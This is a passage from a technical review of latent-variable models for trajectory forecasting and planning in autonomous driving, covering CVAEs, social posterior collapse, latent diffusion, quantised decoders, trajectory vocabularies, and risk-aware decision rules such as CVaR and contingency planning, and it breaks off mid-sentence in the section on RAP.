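PRISM's latent variable improved its plans even though different draws for one scene decoded to nearly the same trajectory. Havrylov and colleagues sought to explain why an earlier training method, Vision Language Planning (VLP), worked. VLP turns the annotations of a recorded scene, including the ego vehicle's future path, into sentences and passes them through the text encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match text with images. An extra loss pulls the planner's internal vector for the ego vehicle towards the resulting text vector. The text branch is used only in training, so it adds no computing time when the car drives.

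Researchers had credited the gains to the language model's understanding of the scene. Havrylov and colleagues tested this by adding VLP to VAD-Tiny and then replacing the text encoder with a small plain network that reads the recorded path and the driving command as numbers. They trained on nuScenes for 35 epochs instead of 60, because 60 would have taken about twelve days per model. The table gives means over three training runs.

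| Version of VAD-Tiny | L2 at 1 s (m) | L2 at 2 s (m) | L2 at 3 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra supervision | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Text encoder | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Small plain network | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

The small network did at least as well, so the improvement did not come from language understanding. Adding the ego vehicle's past path to the extra supervision barely helped, while adding its future path helped most. The benefit evidently came from tying the planner's internal vector to what the driver did next.

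PRISM makes this connection probabilistic by training a CVAE on the ego vehicle's path, with $\beta=0.1$. It only matched the deterministic version of the same supervision when it drew $z$ once per training example, but with two draws its L2 error was about 8% lower on average across the three horizons.

Havrylov and colleagues credit part of this gain to the Gaussian posterior, which can approximate the true posterior better than a single point can. But the version with one draw had the same kind of posterior and no clear advantage. Averaging the reconstruction term over two draws makes the gradient less noisy without changing the expected value of the ELBO, so steadier training is a more likely explanation.

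The 8% is also modest compared with the variation between runs. Plain VAD-Tiny's error at three seconds had a standard deviation of 0.10 m, or 9% of its mean, although the versions with extra supervision varied less, by 0.02 to 0.06 m. The learning curves for the probabilistic comparison average only two runs each. Collision rates varied so much that Havrylov and colleagues relied mainly on L2 error. At one second, the version with the small plain network had a mean collision rate of 0.28% and a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. The 3% relative reduction in collisions they report for PRISM is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. Most papers in this field report a single run, which makes it hard to tell real improvements from chance.

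PRISM's samples lack variety even though it uses the ELBO's mode-covering order, so that order alone does not guarantee varied samples. Havrylov and colleagues suggest two causes. VAD's planner has a separate output for each driving command and selects one deterministically, which leaves little room for a range of plans. The small posterior encoder may also be too simple to capture how the ego vehicle's path depends on the surrounding agents.

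The first explanation is more convincing. The recorded path shows whether the driver yielded or went, so even a small encoder could encode that difference in $z$ without modeling the interaction behind it. The data probably contribute too, because nuScenes contains a lot of straight driving and the command reveals the turns, so much of the remaining uncertainty is about speed.

Havrylov and colleagues see PRISM's latent variable mainly as a regulariser, so they propose combining their training method with a generative planner such as GenAD, whose design they consider inherently multimodal. This would be useful, but the experiment would first have to establish how much GenAD's own samples differ.

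### When the model ignores the other vehicles

A latent variable can also carry plenty of information of the wrong kind. Tang and colleagues found that a CVAE may predict a vehicle's future while ignoring the vehicles around it, a failure they call *social posterior collapse*. The cause is the mismatch between reconstruction and prediction that Sohn and colleagues noted. If a car braked for a merging lorry, its recorded future shows the braking, so in training the model can reconstruct the path without any information about the lorry. On the road, the model has no recorded future to use and has not learned to take the lorry into account.

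A model that ignores a lorry may still produce very varied samples, with the car braking in some and driving on in others, even when the lorry makes braking almost certain. This variety comes from missing information, and it misleads the planner about how likely each outcome is.

To detect the problem, Tang and colleagues changed how the model computes attention weights. The usual softmax gives every neighbour some weight, so a small value is hard to interpret. Their replacement, *1.5-entmax*, can give a weight of exactly zero. For two neighbours with relevance scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while 1.5-entmax gives 1 and 0. The share of surrounding vehicles with a non-zero weight then shows how many can affect the forecast.

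A conditional prior removes the penalty for encoding information about the neighbours in $z$, but does not reward the model for using it. Tang and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary task in which a second decoder predicts the same future from values of $z$ that always come from the conditional prior. This decoder never has access to the recorded future, so it can improve only if the shared networks extract useful information from the traffic. Its loss is the mean squared error, which on its own rewards an average prediction. This probably explains why the main model's samples became less diverse when both tasks shared a decoder, and why Tang and colleagues kept the decoders separate.

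They tested the remedy on Argoverse, a set of urban driving recordings, with five training runs per model. The errors are final displacement errors.

| Model | Surrounding vehicles used (%) | Error of one sample (m) | Best-of-6 error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 1.27 | 4.17 | 2.33 |
| Conditional prior | 0.40 | 3.85 | 2.09 |
| Conditional prior and auxiliary task | 28.5 | 3.52 | 1.98 |

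The plain CVAE, with its conditional prior, ignored almost every surrounding vehicle. Adding the auxiliary task reduced its error by 9% for one sample and by 5% for the best of six. The task does not work equally well every time, as the share of vehicles used had a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points between runs.

On a second dataset, INTERACTION, the benefit depended on the type of road. At intersections, where the road layout largely determines a car's path, the plain CVAE used only 0.18% of the surrounding vehicles but still matched the corrected model's one-sample error of 1.27 m. In motorway merging, where the map is less informative, the correction lowered the error from 0.83 m to 0.65 m.

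Tang and colleagues also tested a corrected model on unfamiliar locations, where its final error was 2.7 m, compared with about 4 m for the plain CVAE. A model that was trained with the auxiliary task but still collapsed had an error of 3.4 m. The auxiliary task therefore helps a little by itself, but more than half of the improvement appears only when the model uses the surrounding traffic.

The remedy did not make predictions for pedestrians more accurate. On the ETH and UCY recordings, a conditional prior alone raised the share of neighbours used from 35% to 71%, and adding the auxiliary task lowered it to 63%. The best-of-20 final error was 0.50 m with a fixed prior, 0.51 m with a conditional prior and 0.54 m with the auxiliary task as well. Tang and colleagues argue that a neighbour's past movements are less useful for predicting a pedestrian's next few seconds, because people on foot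 can change direction quickly and the recorded spaces contain few obstacles.

Non-zero attention shows that a neighbour can influence the forecast, but not that the model uses the information well. When Tang and colleagues removed the map from their motorway model, its three versions attended to similar shares of the surrounding vehicles, but the version with a fixed prior became much less accurate and the corrected version did not.

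### Changing the penalty or the latent variable

The simplest remedy for ordinary posterior collapse is to start training with a low KL weight. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal raise it by 0.00002 per pass through the data, so it reaches only 0.005 after 250 passes. They also give the posterior encoder fewer layers than the conditional prior, and during training they add noise to its output and randomly switch off some of its units. The decoder receives $z$ a second time, halfway through, which makes $z$ harder to ignore.

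In tests by Konstantinidis and colleagues, the CVAE with the smaller weight $\beta$ produced more collisions between forecasts. A small weight may also fail to prevent social posterior collapse. Tang and colleagues warn that a lower penalty lets the encoder take even more information from the recorded future, which gives the model less reason to use the surrounding traffic.

Another approach is to limit how much $z$ can hold. A discrete variable with 25 values, as in Trajectron++, carries at most $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ nats. That is enough to distinguish yielding from going or left from right, but not to describe a whole trajectory, so the decoder must get the rest from the scene. Tang and colleagues think this could reduce social posterior collapse, though they did not test it. They make a similar suggestion about PECNet, a pedestrian model whose posterior encoder receives only the end point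 of the recorded path. Later models limit the latent space with quantised codes or replace the Gaussian with a diffusion process, and LookOut trains a separate sampler to draw samples that are far apart.

Ivanovic and colleagues found that discrete values can also go unused. But if the values correspond to recognisable manoeuvres, researchers can directly compare the model's probability for each manoeuvre with how often drivers make it.

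## Later models that keep a latent trajectory space

GenAD uses one Gaussian latent space both to generate plausible trajectories and to represent the uncertainty that the scene leaves unresolved. Models from 2025 and 2026 have mostly kept the decoder, but they either represent the uncertainty with another method or no longer represent it.

### ORION: from a language model to a trajectory

ORION connects a vision-language model to GenAD's decoder through a planning token that summarizes the model's interpretation of the camera images and instructions. As in GenAD, the scene-based Gaussian is the first argument of the KL term, but ORION computes it from the planning token. ORION also forecasts the movements of other vehicles, but as a separate training task, so a sample of $z$ represents only the car's own future.

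The planner outputs six trajectories, which *ORION* calls modes. Each belongs to one of Bench2Drive's six navigation commands, such as a left turn, so they are not six ways of handling the same traffic. If the command is to go straight, a plan to yield and a plan to go first would have to come from different draws of $z$. *ORION* reports no measure of how much such draws differ.

They did test other ways of getting a trajectory out of the same language model:

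| Output method | Bench2Drive driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates written as text | 42.23 | 13.14 |
| Plain network applied to the planning token | 70.73 | 45.12 |
| Diffusion planner | 71.97 | 46.54 |
| VAE with GRU decoder | 77.74 | 54.62 |

The VAE completed about 120 of the 220 routes without an infraction, and the diffusion planner about 102. In the open-loop test, the VAE's collision rate was 0.47%, about half the diffusion planner's 0.96%. ORION's developers think that the VAE connects the language model's reasoning to trajectories more directly and trains more stably.

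Other explanations are possible. The diffusion planner starts from typical trajectories found by clustering and outputs 20 candidates that the system must choose among, whereas the navigation command selects the VAE's output. The 5.8-point gap in driving score is also only slightly larger than the roughly 5 points by which repeated runs of one model can differ. The comparison with the plain network doesn't isolate the latent space either, because that network also lacks the GRU, which contributed about as much as the latent space in GenAD's ablations. Both effects are much smaller than the effect of training ORION to recognise the state of traffic signals, which raised an early version's driving score from 56.33 to 74.65.

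On nuScenes, ORION's L2 error of 0.34 m was worse than that of several other planners that use language models. Its developers suggest that the VAE suits the varied manoeuvres in Bench2Drive better than the mostly straight driving in nuScenes. This explanation is unconvincing, because a single Gaussian should fit data with one dominant manoeuvre more easily than data with many.

### UniDrive-WM: a latent variable without the KL term

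*UniDrive-WM* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ext

ended ORION with a module that generates an image of the road ahead, conditioned on the planned trajectory. The image includes other road users, but the planner's latent variable covers only the ego vehicle. The researchers kept a Gaussian $z$ for the plan but omitted the KL term, which they found could destabilise training. The remaining planning loss penalises collisions, crossing the road boundary, and squared distance from the recorded trajectory.

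Little of the variational model survives this change. In ORION the KL term ties the scene-based Gaussian to the recorded future. Without it, the planner has to learn by decoding its own $z$ and comparing the result with the recording. If $D(z)$ is the decoded position and $y$ the recorded one, the expected squared error over draws of $z$ is

$$\mathbb E_z\big[(D(z)-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E_z[D(z)]-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_z[D(z)].$$

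Any variation among the draws adds to the loss, so the loss favours a decoder that ignores the noise and returns the average path. In the obstacle example, that path leads straight into the obstacle. A collision penalty can push the path off the obstacle, but it doesn't reward the network for producing paths on both sides. This fits the digit experiment by Sohn and colleagues, where $z$ brought no improvement without the posterior encoder. Xiong and colleagues describe their decoded trajectories as diverse but report no measure of diversity.

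Dropping the KL term does not seem to have made the plans less accurate. Without its image generator, UniDrive-WM has an L2 error of 1.130 m at three seconds on Bench2Drive's recordings and a collision rate of 0.746%. ORION, which has the KL term, has an error of 1.129 m and a collision rate of 0.743%. The comparison is imperfect because UniDrive-WM reuses ORION's trained vision module, but it suggests that the KL term contributed little to the accuracy of a single plan. Adding the image generator lowers UniDrive-WM's error to 1.079 m and its collision rate to 0.668%. In simulation, the better of UniDrive-WM's two versions has a driving score of 79.31, too close to ORION's 77.74 to show which model is better.

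### LAP: diffusion in a latent space

The planner that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LAP*, developed assigns compression and uncertainty to separate networks. Its inputs are the tracked positions of vehicles, lanes, obstacles and the route, not camera images. Zhang and colleagues first trained a VAE on trajectories alone, with no information about the scene. It compresses each trajectory into ten numbers, and its loss is

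$$\|y-\hat y\|^2+0.01\,\|\Delta(y-\hat y)\|^2+10^{-6}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $y$ is the recorded trajectory, $\hat y$ the reconstruction, and $\Delta$ the change from one time step to the next. The second term encourages smooth motion. The KL term has a very small weight. An encoder that returned a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 in all ten components would have a KL divergence of 8.2 nats, which adds 0.000008 to the loss. The prior therefore has almost no influence, and the planner never samples from it.

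The uncertainty comes from a second network, a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise. Training takes the latent vector $z_0$ of a recorded trajectory and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon ,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise). The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and the scene, and learns to predict $z_0$ with a squared-error loss. To generate a plan, the program starts from pure noise, predicts $z_0$, moves to a lower noise level in the direction of that prediction, and repeats. The VAE's decoder then turns the final latent vector into a trajectory. Running this process on compressed vectors instead of waypoints is called *latent diffusion*.

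Squared error normally leads to averaging, and diffusion avoids it only by taking several steps. Suppose that $z_0$ is −2 for drivers who yield and +2 for those who go first, with equal probability. The best possible prediction is then

$$\mathbb E[z_0\mid z_t]=2\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\alpha_t z_t}{\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

With LAP's noise settings and the standard schedule, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.007 at the start. A starting value of $z_t=1$ gives a prediction of 0.03, almost exactly midway between yielding and going. An ideal one-step planner of this kind would therefore hardly be multimodal. A second step from the point where signal and noise are equally strong gives $2\tanh(2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the initial noise. With two steps, only about 22% of draws end within 1 of the midpoint, and more steps would reduce that share further.

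LAP nevertheless drives about as well with one step as with two. The tests use nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or react according to the Intelligent Driver Model. The tests compare LAP with Diffusion Planner, an earlier system that applies diffusion directly to waypoints.

| nuPlan test set and traffic | Diffusion Planner | LAP, one step | LAP, two steps |
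|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed | 89.64 | 89.15 | 89.37 |
| Val14, reactive | 82.80 | 81.82 | 82.23 |
| Test14, replayed | 88.84 | 89.85 | 90.64 |
| Test14, reactive | 82.61 | 84.24 | 85.32 |
| Test14-hard, replayed | 75.44 | 78.11 | 78.52 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 68.95 | 69.05 | 70.53 |
| Time per plan (ms) | 202.60 | 18.81 | 21.69 |

LAP is nine to eleven times faster because it needs fewer steps, and it scores higher on two of the three test sets. Using ten steps gave 78.33 on the hard set with replayed traffic, no better than using two. Either the average of the plausible plans is usually a good plan in these scenes, or the scores rarely depend on the difference.

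The latent space accounts for only part of LAP's higher scores. Zhang and colleagues also trained LAP's internal features to match those of Diffusion Planner. In a smaller version of LAP, this step raised the score on the hard set from 74.13, below Diffusion Planner's 75.44, to 76.49. The ablations also show that a more accurate autoencoder does not necessarily improve planning. Training the VAE for 200 passes instead of 120 improved its reconstructions but lowered the planning score from 76.38 to 74.72. The score was 74.41 with five latent numbers instead of ten.

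LAP's samples for one scene are more spread out than Diffusion Planner's. On average they lie 2.03 m apart, and 4.55 m apart at their end points, compared with 0.88 m and 1.98 m for Diffusion Planner. The result depends partly on how much noise each planner starts from, and Zhang and colleagues give that setting only for LAP. A distance in metres also doesn't distinguish two manoeuvres from one manoeuvre at different speeds. Zhang and colleagues report that trajectories with the same intent lie close together in the latent space, but they obtained the intent labels by clustering the trajectories' shapes. The finding therefore shows that similar trajectories have similar codes, but is little evidence of how the planner chooses between manoeuvres.

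LAP also generates trajectories for the ten nearest vehicles. The diffusion network processes all eleven latent vectors together, so it could coordinate the vehicles within a sample, as the decoder of Casas and colleagues does. Zhang and colleagues score only the ego vehicle's driving and do not report how often sampled trajectories collide with each other.

### LaPla: a frozen decoder and quantised codes

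Yao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds*, kept the decoder but removed the distribution. Their planner, LaPla, starts from a *vector-quantised* autoencoder, which replaces each latent vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, or codebook. LaPla's version then repeats this on the remainder, which is the difference between the vector and that entry. With single numbers instead of vectors, 7.3 might be matched to 5 in a first codebook of 0, 5 and 10. The remainder of 2.3 would be matched to 2 in a second codebook of −2, 0 and 2, and the stored value would be 5 + 2 = 7.

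LaPla has four codebooks with 64, 64, 128 and 128 entries. They allow about 67 million combinations per time step, or 18 nats, compared with 3.2 nats for the 25 values in Trajectron++. The codes represent precise motion rather than a type of manoeuvre. The average reconstruction error is about 1 cm, and it falls to 4 mm when the encoder also receives the car's recent motion. A single codebook with the same total of 384 entries has an average error of 12 cm.

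After this stage, Yao and colleagues froze the decoder and trained a vision-language model to supply its input. For each future time step, the model predicts a continuous latent vector, which goes to the decoder without being rounded to a codebook entry. LaPla uses no prior or random draw and generates no trajectories for other vehicles. It produces 20 candidates by adding 20 learned offsets to the predicted vectors. Training rewards only the candidate closest to the recording, so the offsets have no probabilities.

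In the ablation on nuScenes, freezing the pretrained decoder gave the lowest average L2 error, 0.60 m. The error was 1.13 m when training could still change the decoder, and 1.81 m with a plain output network instead. However, the 0.60 m is the error of the best of 20 candidates, selected using the recorded path, so it can't be compared with GenAD's 0.91 m for a single plan. Yao and colleagues do not specify whether the plain network also had 20 attempts. Even with the best of 20 candidates selected this way, LaPla's collision rate was 0.52%, against 0.43% for GenAD.

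For closed-loop driving, Yao and colleagues trained LaPla without the offsets, so it outputs one deterministic plan. In 60 scenarios in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, LaPla succeeded in 37, while the better version of AutoVLA, a planner that outputs motion as discrete tokens, succeeded in 17. LaPla caused collisions in 7 scenarios and that version of AutoVLA in 3. They attribute the difference to LaPla's more active driving, since AutoVLA often got stuck. These results support using a pretrained decoder, but they are not evidence about whether a latent space can represent several futures.

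### MeanFuser: several starting points for the noise

The planner in *MeanFuser* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has no trajectory autoencoder. It transforms noise directly into a plan by *flow matching*, in which a network learns a velocity that carries each noise point towards the data. Following that velocity exactly takes many small steps. At the start, the best velocity at a noise point $x_0$ is $\mathbb E[x_1]-x_0$, where $x_1$ is a recorded trajectory, so one large step lands on the average trajectory, which is the same problem that one-step diffusion has.

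MeanFuser's network learns the average velocity over the whole path instead. If $v$ is the velocity at one moment, the average between times $r$ and $t$ is

$$u(z_t,r,t)=\frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(z_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Multiplying by $t-r$ and differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

$$u=v-(t-r)\frac{du}{dt},$$

which provides a training target without computing the integral. In the obstacle example, a noise point that would eventually flow to +2 can now get there in one step.

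MeanFuser also replaces the single Gaussian for the noise with a mixture of eight Gaussians, fitted to clusters of recorded trajectories. Training updates only the component nearest to the recorded trajectory. During driving, the model draws one point from each component and decodes the points in parallel into eight candidate trajectories, all for the ego vehicle. The components have equal fixed weights, so the candidates don't show how likely each manoeuvre is. A final module combines the candidates into one plan.

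On NAVSIM the full model scores 89.0 and runs at 59 frames per second. Replacing ordinary noise with the mixture raised the score of an intermediate version from 87.3 to 88.2. It also cut the number of scenes in which all 16 candidates left the drivable area from 143 to 58. Versions with 2 to 32 mixture components score between 88.4 and 89.0, so the number of components matters little.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the final module with a plain average of the candidates, the score fell to 71.2, so the candidates must be far apart in some scenes. In one illustrated scene, their speeds range from 3.45 to 9.11 m/s. But on average, the car's outlines in the eight candidates share 70% of their combined area. For a car 5 m long and candidates that differ only in distance travelled, that is a spread of less than a metre. These results are consistent if the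 candidates nearly coincide in most scenes and differ widely in the rest.

### VADv2 and fixed sets of trajectories

*VADv2* dates from 2024, and its conference version from 2026 (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the latent space with a *trajectory vocabulary*, a fixed list of 4,096 trajectories taken from recordings of human driving. The selection starts with a random trajectory and repeatedly adds the one whose end point is furthest from those already chosen. People drove every trajectory in the list, so a car can follow any of them.

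The network compares each candidate with the scene and returns a probability. Training treats the candidate closest to the recorded path as the correct answer, and a second loss lowers the probability of candidates that would hit another road user or cross the road boundary. In the obstacle example, passes on the left and right would each get about half of the probability, and driving straight ahead would get almost none. The probability of a manoeuvre is the sum of the probabilities of the candidates that perform it, so no random sampling is needed.

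The second loss moves these probabilities away from the frequencies of human driving. Jiang and colleagues give a formula that scores each candidate separately with a sigmoid function, so the scores form a probability distribution only after they are scaled to sum to one. The probabilities apply to the ego vehicle's options, and VADv2 forecasts other road users with a separate output.

Wang and colleagues generate trajectories partly because a fixed list may not contain the one a scene requires. They list a NAVSIM score of 80.9 for VADv2, but the two systems differ in much more than the vocabulary. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-JEPA*, provide evidence that a large set of recorded trajectories is good enough. They trained a trajectory autoencoder, discarded its decoder, and used the predicted latent vector to find similar trajectories among 110,335 recorded ones. Taking the closest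 match scored 87.6 on NAVSIM. Retrieving 300 and choosing among them with a learned scorer scored 91.3, but they trained that scorer on labels based on the benchmark's own rules, and MeanFuser did not use such labels.

### Cost, probabilities and diversity

The speeds in the table come from different hardware and cover different parts of each system, so they indicate only the rough cost.

| Model | Cost of generating a plan | Probability of a manoeuvre | Evidence that candidates differ |
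|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | One draw and one GRU pass, after the language model | Only by sorting many draws | None reported for a single command |
| UniDrive-WM | One decoding pass; 2 frames per second with the faster image generator | No trained distribution over futures | None reported |
| LAP | One or two denoising steps; 19–22 ms | Only by sorting many samples | End points 4.55 m apart on average |
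| LaPla | One pass; 1.6 frames per second in simulation | None | 20 candidates in open-loop tests, one plan in simulation |
| MeanFuser | One step for eight candidates; 59 frames per second | None, as all components have equal weight | 70% overlap on average, but averaging the candidates costs 17.8 points |
| VADv2 | One pass that scores 4,096 trajectories | A score for every candidate | Candidates differ by construction |

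ORION is the closest of the six to GenAD's variational design, but its developers have not measured whether its samples vary. They might not, since PRISM's samples were nearly identical. VADv2 is the only one of the six that scores every option directly. LAP is the only one whose samples include other vehicles' futures as well as the ego vehicle's. To estimate how likely an oncoming car is to yield, a planner using LAP would have to draw many samples and count those in which the car yields. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether such counts match what drivers do.

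## Choosing one plan from many predicted futures

A car can follow only one trajectory, so it needs a way to choose a plan based on the futures a model predicts. GenAD and ORION draw one value of $z$ and drive the trajectory it decodes to. This imitates human drivers, because the distribution is learned from recordings of them. If one driver in ten squeezes past cyclists on a certain kind of bend, a perfectly trained model will do so one time in ten. Taking the most probable trajectory would avoid that manoeuvre, but it still wouldn't weigh the consequences. The plan would be the same even if hitting a cyclist were ten times as harmful, because the recordings would be the same.

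Collision penalties in training, such as those in VAD and GenAD, make the model less likely to produce some bad trajectories. But they don't compare how well each available plan would perform in each future that could follow from the present scene.

### Expected cost, worst case and CVaR

Such a comparison needs a cost function $c(\tau,Y)$, which gives the cost of plan $\tau$ if the traffic follows future $Y$. It usually adds up terms for collisions, discomfort and lost progress. Given $K$ futures $Y_k$ with probabilities $p_k$, a planner can choose the plan with the lowest *expected cost*,

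$$\min_\tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,c(\tau,Y_k),$$

or the plan with the best *worst case*,

$$\min_\tau\max_k c(\tau,Y_k).$$

The worst-case rule does not use the probabilities of the predicted futures. A planner can apply it to sampled futures, or search for values of the other road users' latent variables that produce a bad future.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $a$ of futures, and it lies between the expected cost and the worst-case cost. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction where an oncoming car turns across its path in one of ten equally likely futures. Keeping speed has a cost of 100 in that future and 0 in the other nine. The expected cost is 10 and the worst-case cost is 100. With $a = 0.2$, the CVaR is the average over the two worst futures, which have costs of 100 and 0, so it is 50.

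For a cost $C$ with any distribution, the definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(C)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1a\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,C-t)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example the minimum is at $t=0$, where the expression is $10/0.2=50$.

Now suppose that braking at once has a cost of 20 in every future. The expected-cost rule keeps speed, because 10 is less than 20, while the worst-case rule brakes. With CVaR, the choice depends on $a$. The CVaR of keeping speed is $10/a$ when $a$ is at least 0.1, so the planner brakes if $a$ is below 0.5 and keeps speed if it is above. The forecasts do not determine $a$, so the engineers have to choose it.

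*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) compared the three rules using the same rule-based planner and diffusion forecaster. On nuPlan's usual test set, all the planners scored between 91 and 92 out of 100, so the choice of rule hardly mattered in ordinary traffic. Zhao and Soatto therefore built scenes in which a pedestrian runs or walks across the road without warning, or a driver runs a red light. The overall score also covers versions of the pedestrian scenes with more traffic.

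| Decision rule | Running pedestrian | Walking pedestrian | Red-light runner | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| CVaR, worst half | 68.3 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 86.5 | 79.4 |

More caution helped with the running pedestrian but was dangerous with the walking one. In the walking case, the car should speed up slightly and pass before the pedestrian reaches its lane. If it slows down, the pedestrian steps in front of it when the car no longer has room to stop. Caution can therefore reduce safety as well as progress. Zhao and Soatto tested CVaR with only one tail, the worst half, so another value of $a$ might have worked better.

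### LookOut: a shared first action and a branch for each future

All three rules, as defined so far, commit the car to one plan for the whole horizon. In practice, the car replans several times a second and can wait for more information. *LookOut* (Cui, Casas and colleagues, 2021) introduced a planner that takes this into account. They started with the scene-consistent latent variable model described earlier, using a fixed standard normal prior, trained it on the ATG4D recordings and then froze its decoder.

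Independent draws from a prior often repeat the same outcome, so Cui and colleagues replaced them with a learned sampler that returns $K=15$ scene samples at once. Given the features $X$ of all the agents, it computes

$$Z_k=b_k(X)+A_k(X)\,\varepsilon,\qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

where the networks $b_k$ and $A_k$ shift and stretch the same random noise $\varepsilon$ differently for each future. On the road, the program sets $\varepsilon$ to zero, so a given scene always produces the same 15 futures. Cui and colleagues wanted this repeatability for safety testing.

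The sampler's training objective has four parts:

- The distance between the recorded future and the closest of the 15 samples should be small.
- The ego plans that suit the different futures should be far apart. A car that cuts in counts for a lot here, while a car turning off behind the ego vehicle counts for little.
- The futures themselves should differ, which gives the sampler something to learn from in scenes where nobody interacts with the ego vehicle.
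- A KL penalty keeps each $Z_k$ close to the prior, where the decoder had its training.

The best ego plan does not change smoothly with the forecast, so the second part cannot supply an ordinary gradient. The researchers used REINFORCE, a method that raises the probability of random draws that earned a high reward. Freezing the decoder matters for this part because training could otherwise change the decoder to increase the reward by making cars appear directly in front of the ego vehicle.

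The sampler is designed to spread the futures out, so their frequencies do not indicate how likely they are. Another network therefore assigns each future a probability. Its training target gives future $Y_k$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-10\,\|Y_k-Y\|)$, where $Y$ is the recorded future. The loss is the KL divergence with the network's distribution as the first argument.

That order can badly understate rare futures. Suppose that in scenes the network cannot distinguish, future A happens 90% of the time and future B 10%, and the two are one unit apart. The loss is smallest when the network's distribution is a weighted geometric average of the targets, which gives B a probability of about 0.03%. The opposite order would give it about 10%.

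The planner uses these probabilities for only part of its decision. It chooses a first action $\tau_{0:t}$, lasting one second, by minimising

$$\max_k c(\tau_{0:t},Y_k)+\sum_k p_k\min_{\tau_{t:T}}c(\tau_{t:T},Y_k).$$

The first term applies the worst-case rule to the next second, so even a very unlikely future counts fully. The second term uses the best continuation for each future over the following four seconds, starting from where the first action ends. This approach is called *contingency planning*. The program searches about 240 first actions, with about 260 continuations each.

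In the junction example, suppose the car can ease off for a second at a cost of 2. It then carries on at no further cost if the oncoming car waits, or brakes at a cost of 15 if the oncoming car turns.

| Plan | Expected cost | CVaR, worst fifth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Brake at once | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ease off, then decide | 3.5 | 9.5 | 17 |

Postponing the decision is the best choice under every rule, but the calculation assumes that after one second the car will know which future is happening. If the oncoming driver is still undecided by then, the car faces the same uncertainty with less room to brake, and the formula has rated waiting too favorably. LookOut also needs its 15 futures to cover the dangerous outcomes, since it prepares no branch for an event missing from all of them.

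### LookOut's results

Cui and colleagues tested the system in 18-second simulations that recreated difficult recorded situations with artificial lidar data. Other cars reacted if the ego vehicle departed from the recording. The baselines combined several forecasters with PLT, an earlier planner that commits to the single trajectory with the lowest expected cost.

LookOut collided in 7.93% of simulations and travelled 62.7 m on average. Casas and colleagues' forecaster, combined with PLT, collided in 10.98% and travelled 60.8 m. A CVAE that predicts each agent independently, also combined with PLT, had the collision rate closest to LookOut's, at 8.54%, and travelled 55.9 m. Every published collision rate is a multiple of 1/164, which suggests 164 simulations. If so, LookOut crashed 13 times and the independent CVAE 14 times.

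The ablations change one or two parts of LookOut at a time. The crash counts assume 164 simulations.

| Version | Collision rate (%) | Crashes | Progress (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LookOut | 7.93 | 13 | 62.7 |
| Independent draws from the prior, equal probabilities | 9.15 | 15 | 64.9 |
| No reward for differing ego plans | 10.98 | 18 | 68.8 |
| Learned sampler, equal probabilities | 9.15 | 15 | 60.2 |
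| PLT instead of the contingency planner | 12.80 | 21 | 55.9 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The best evidence for contingency planning comes from pooling results for the seven forecasters, including LookOut's own sampler, that were tested with both planners. Switching from PLT to the contingency planner reduced total crashes from 144 to 116 and increased progress with all seven. Crashes rose with only one, the independent CVAE, from 14 to 16. Sideways acceleration also increased, perhaps because the car steered around obstacles more actively.

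Diverse forecasts alone did not help. With PLT, LookOut's sampler led to less progress and 21 crashes, three more than the plain model of Casas and colleagues. A planner that must find one trajectory for 15 very different futures has few good options, while a contingency planner can respond to each future separately. Adding the reward for differing plans cut crashes from 18 to 13 but also reduced the average distance by 6 m, the usual trade-off between safety and progress.

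### RAP: moving the caution into the forecast

A planner needs many samples to estimate CVaR directly. In the junction example, four samples miss the turning car 66% of the time, and the estimated CVaR of keeping speed is then 0 instead of 50. *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) distorts the forecast in advance so that a planner can estimate the CVaR with a plain average over a few samples.

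Conditional value at risk (CVaR) equals the highest expected cost over a set of altered distributions. When CVaR averages the worst fifth of outcomes, the set contains every distribution that raises no future's probability more than fivefold. If the probability of the turn rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected cost of keeping speed becomes 50, which equals the CVaR. The fivefold limit determines which forecasting errors CVaR covers. If the turn is eight times as likely as the model predicts, even the altered distribution understates its probability, and a future with a predicted probability of zero stays at zero.

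RAP starts from a trained CVAE and freezes it. An extra encoder then takes the scene $x$, the desired risk level $\sigma=1-a$ and the robot's planned trajectory $\tau$, and returns a shifted Gaussian $q$ over $z$. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw $z$ from the original conditional prior, decode the futures, and estimate the CVaR of the robot's cost, $r$.
2. Draw $z$ from the shifted Gaussian, decode with the same decoder, and compute the plain average cost, $\hat r$.
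3. Adjust the extra encoder to reduce the loss

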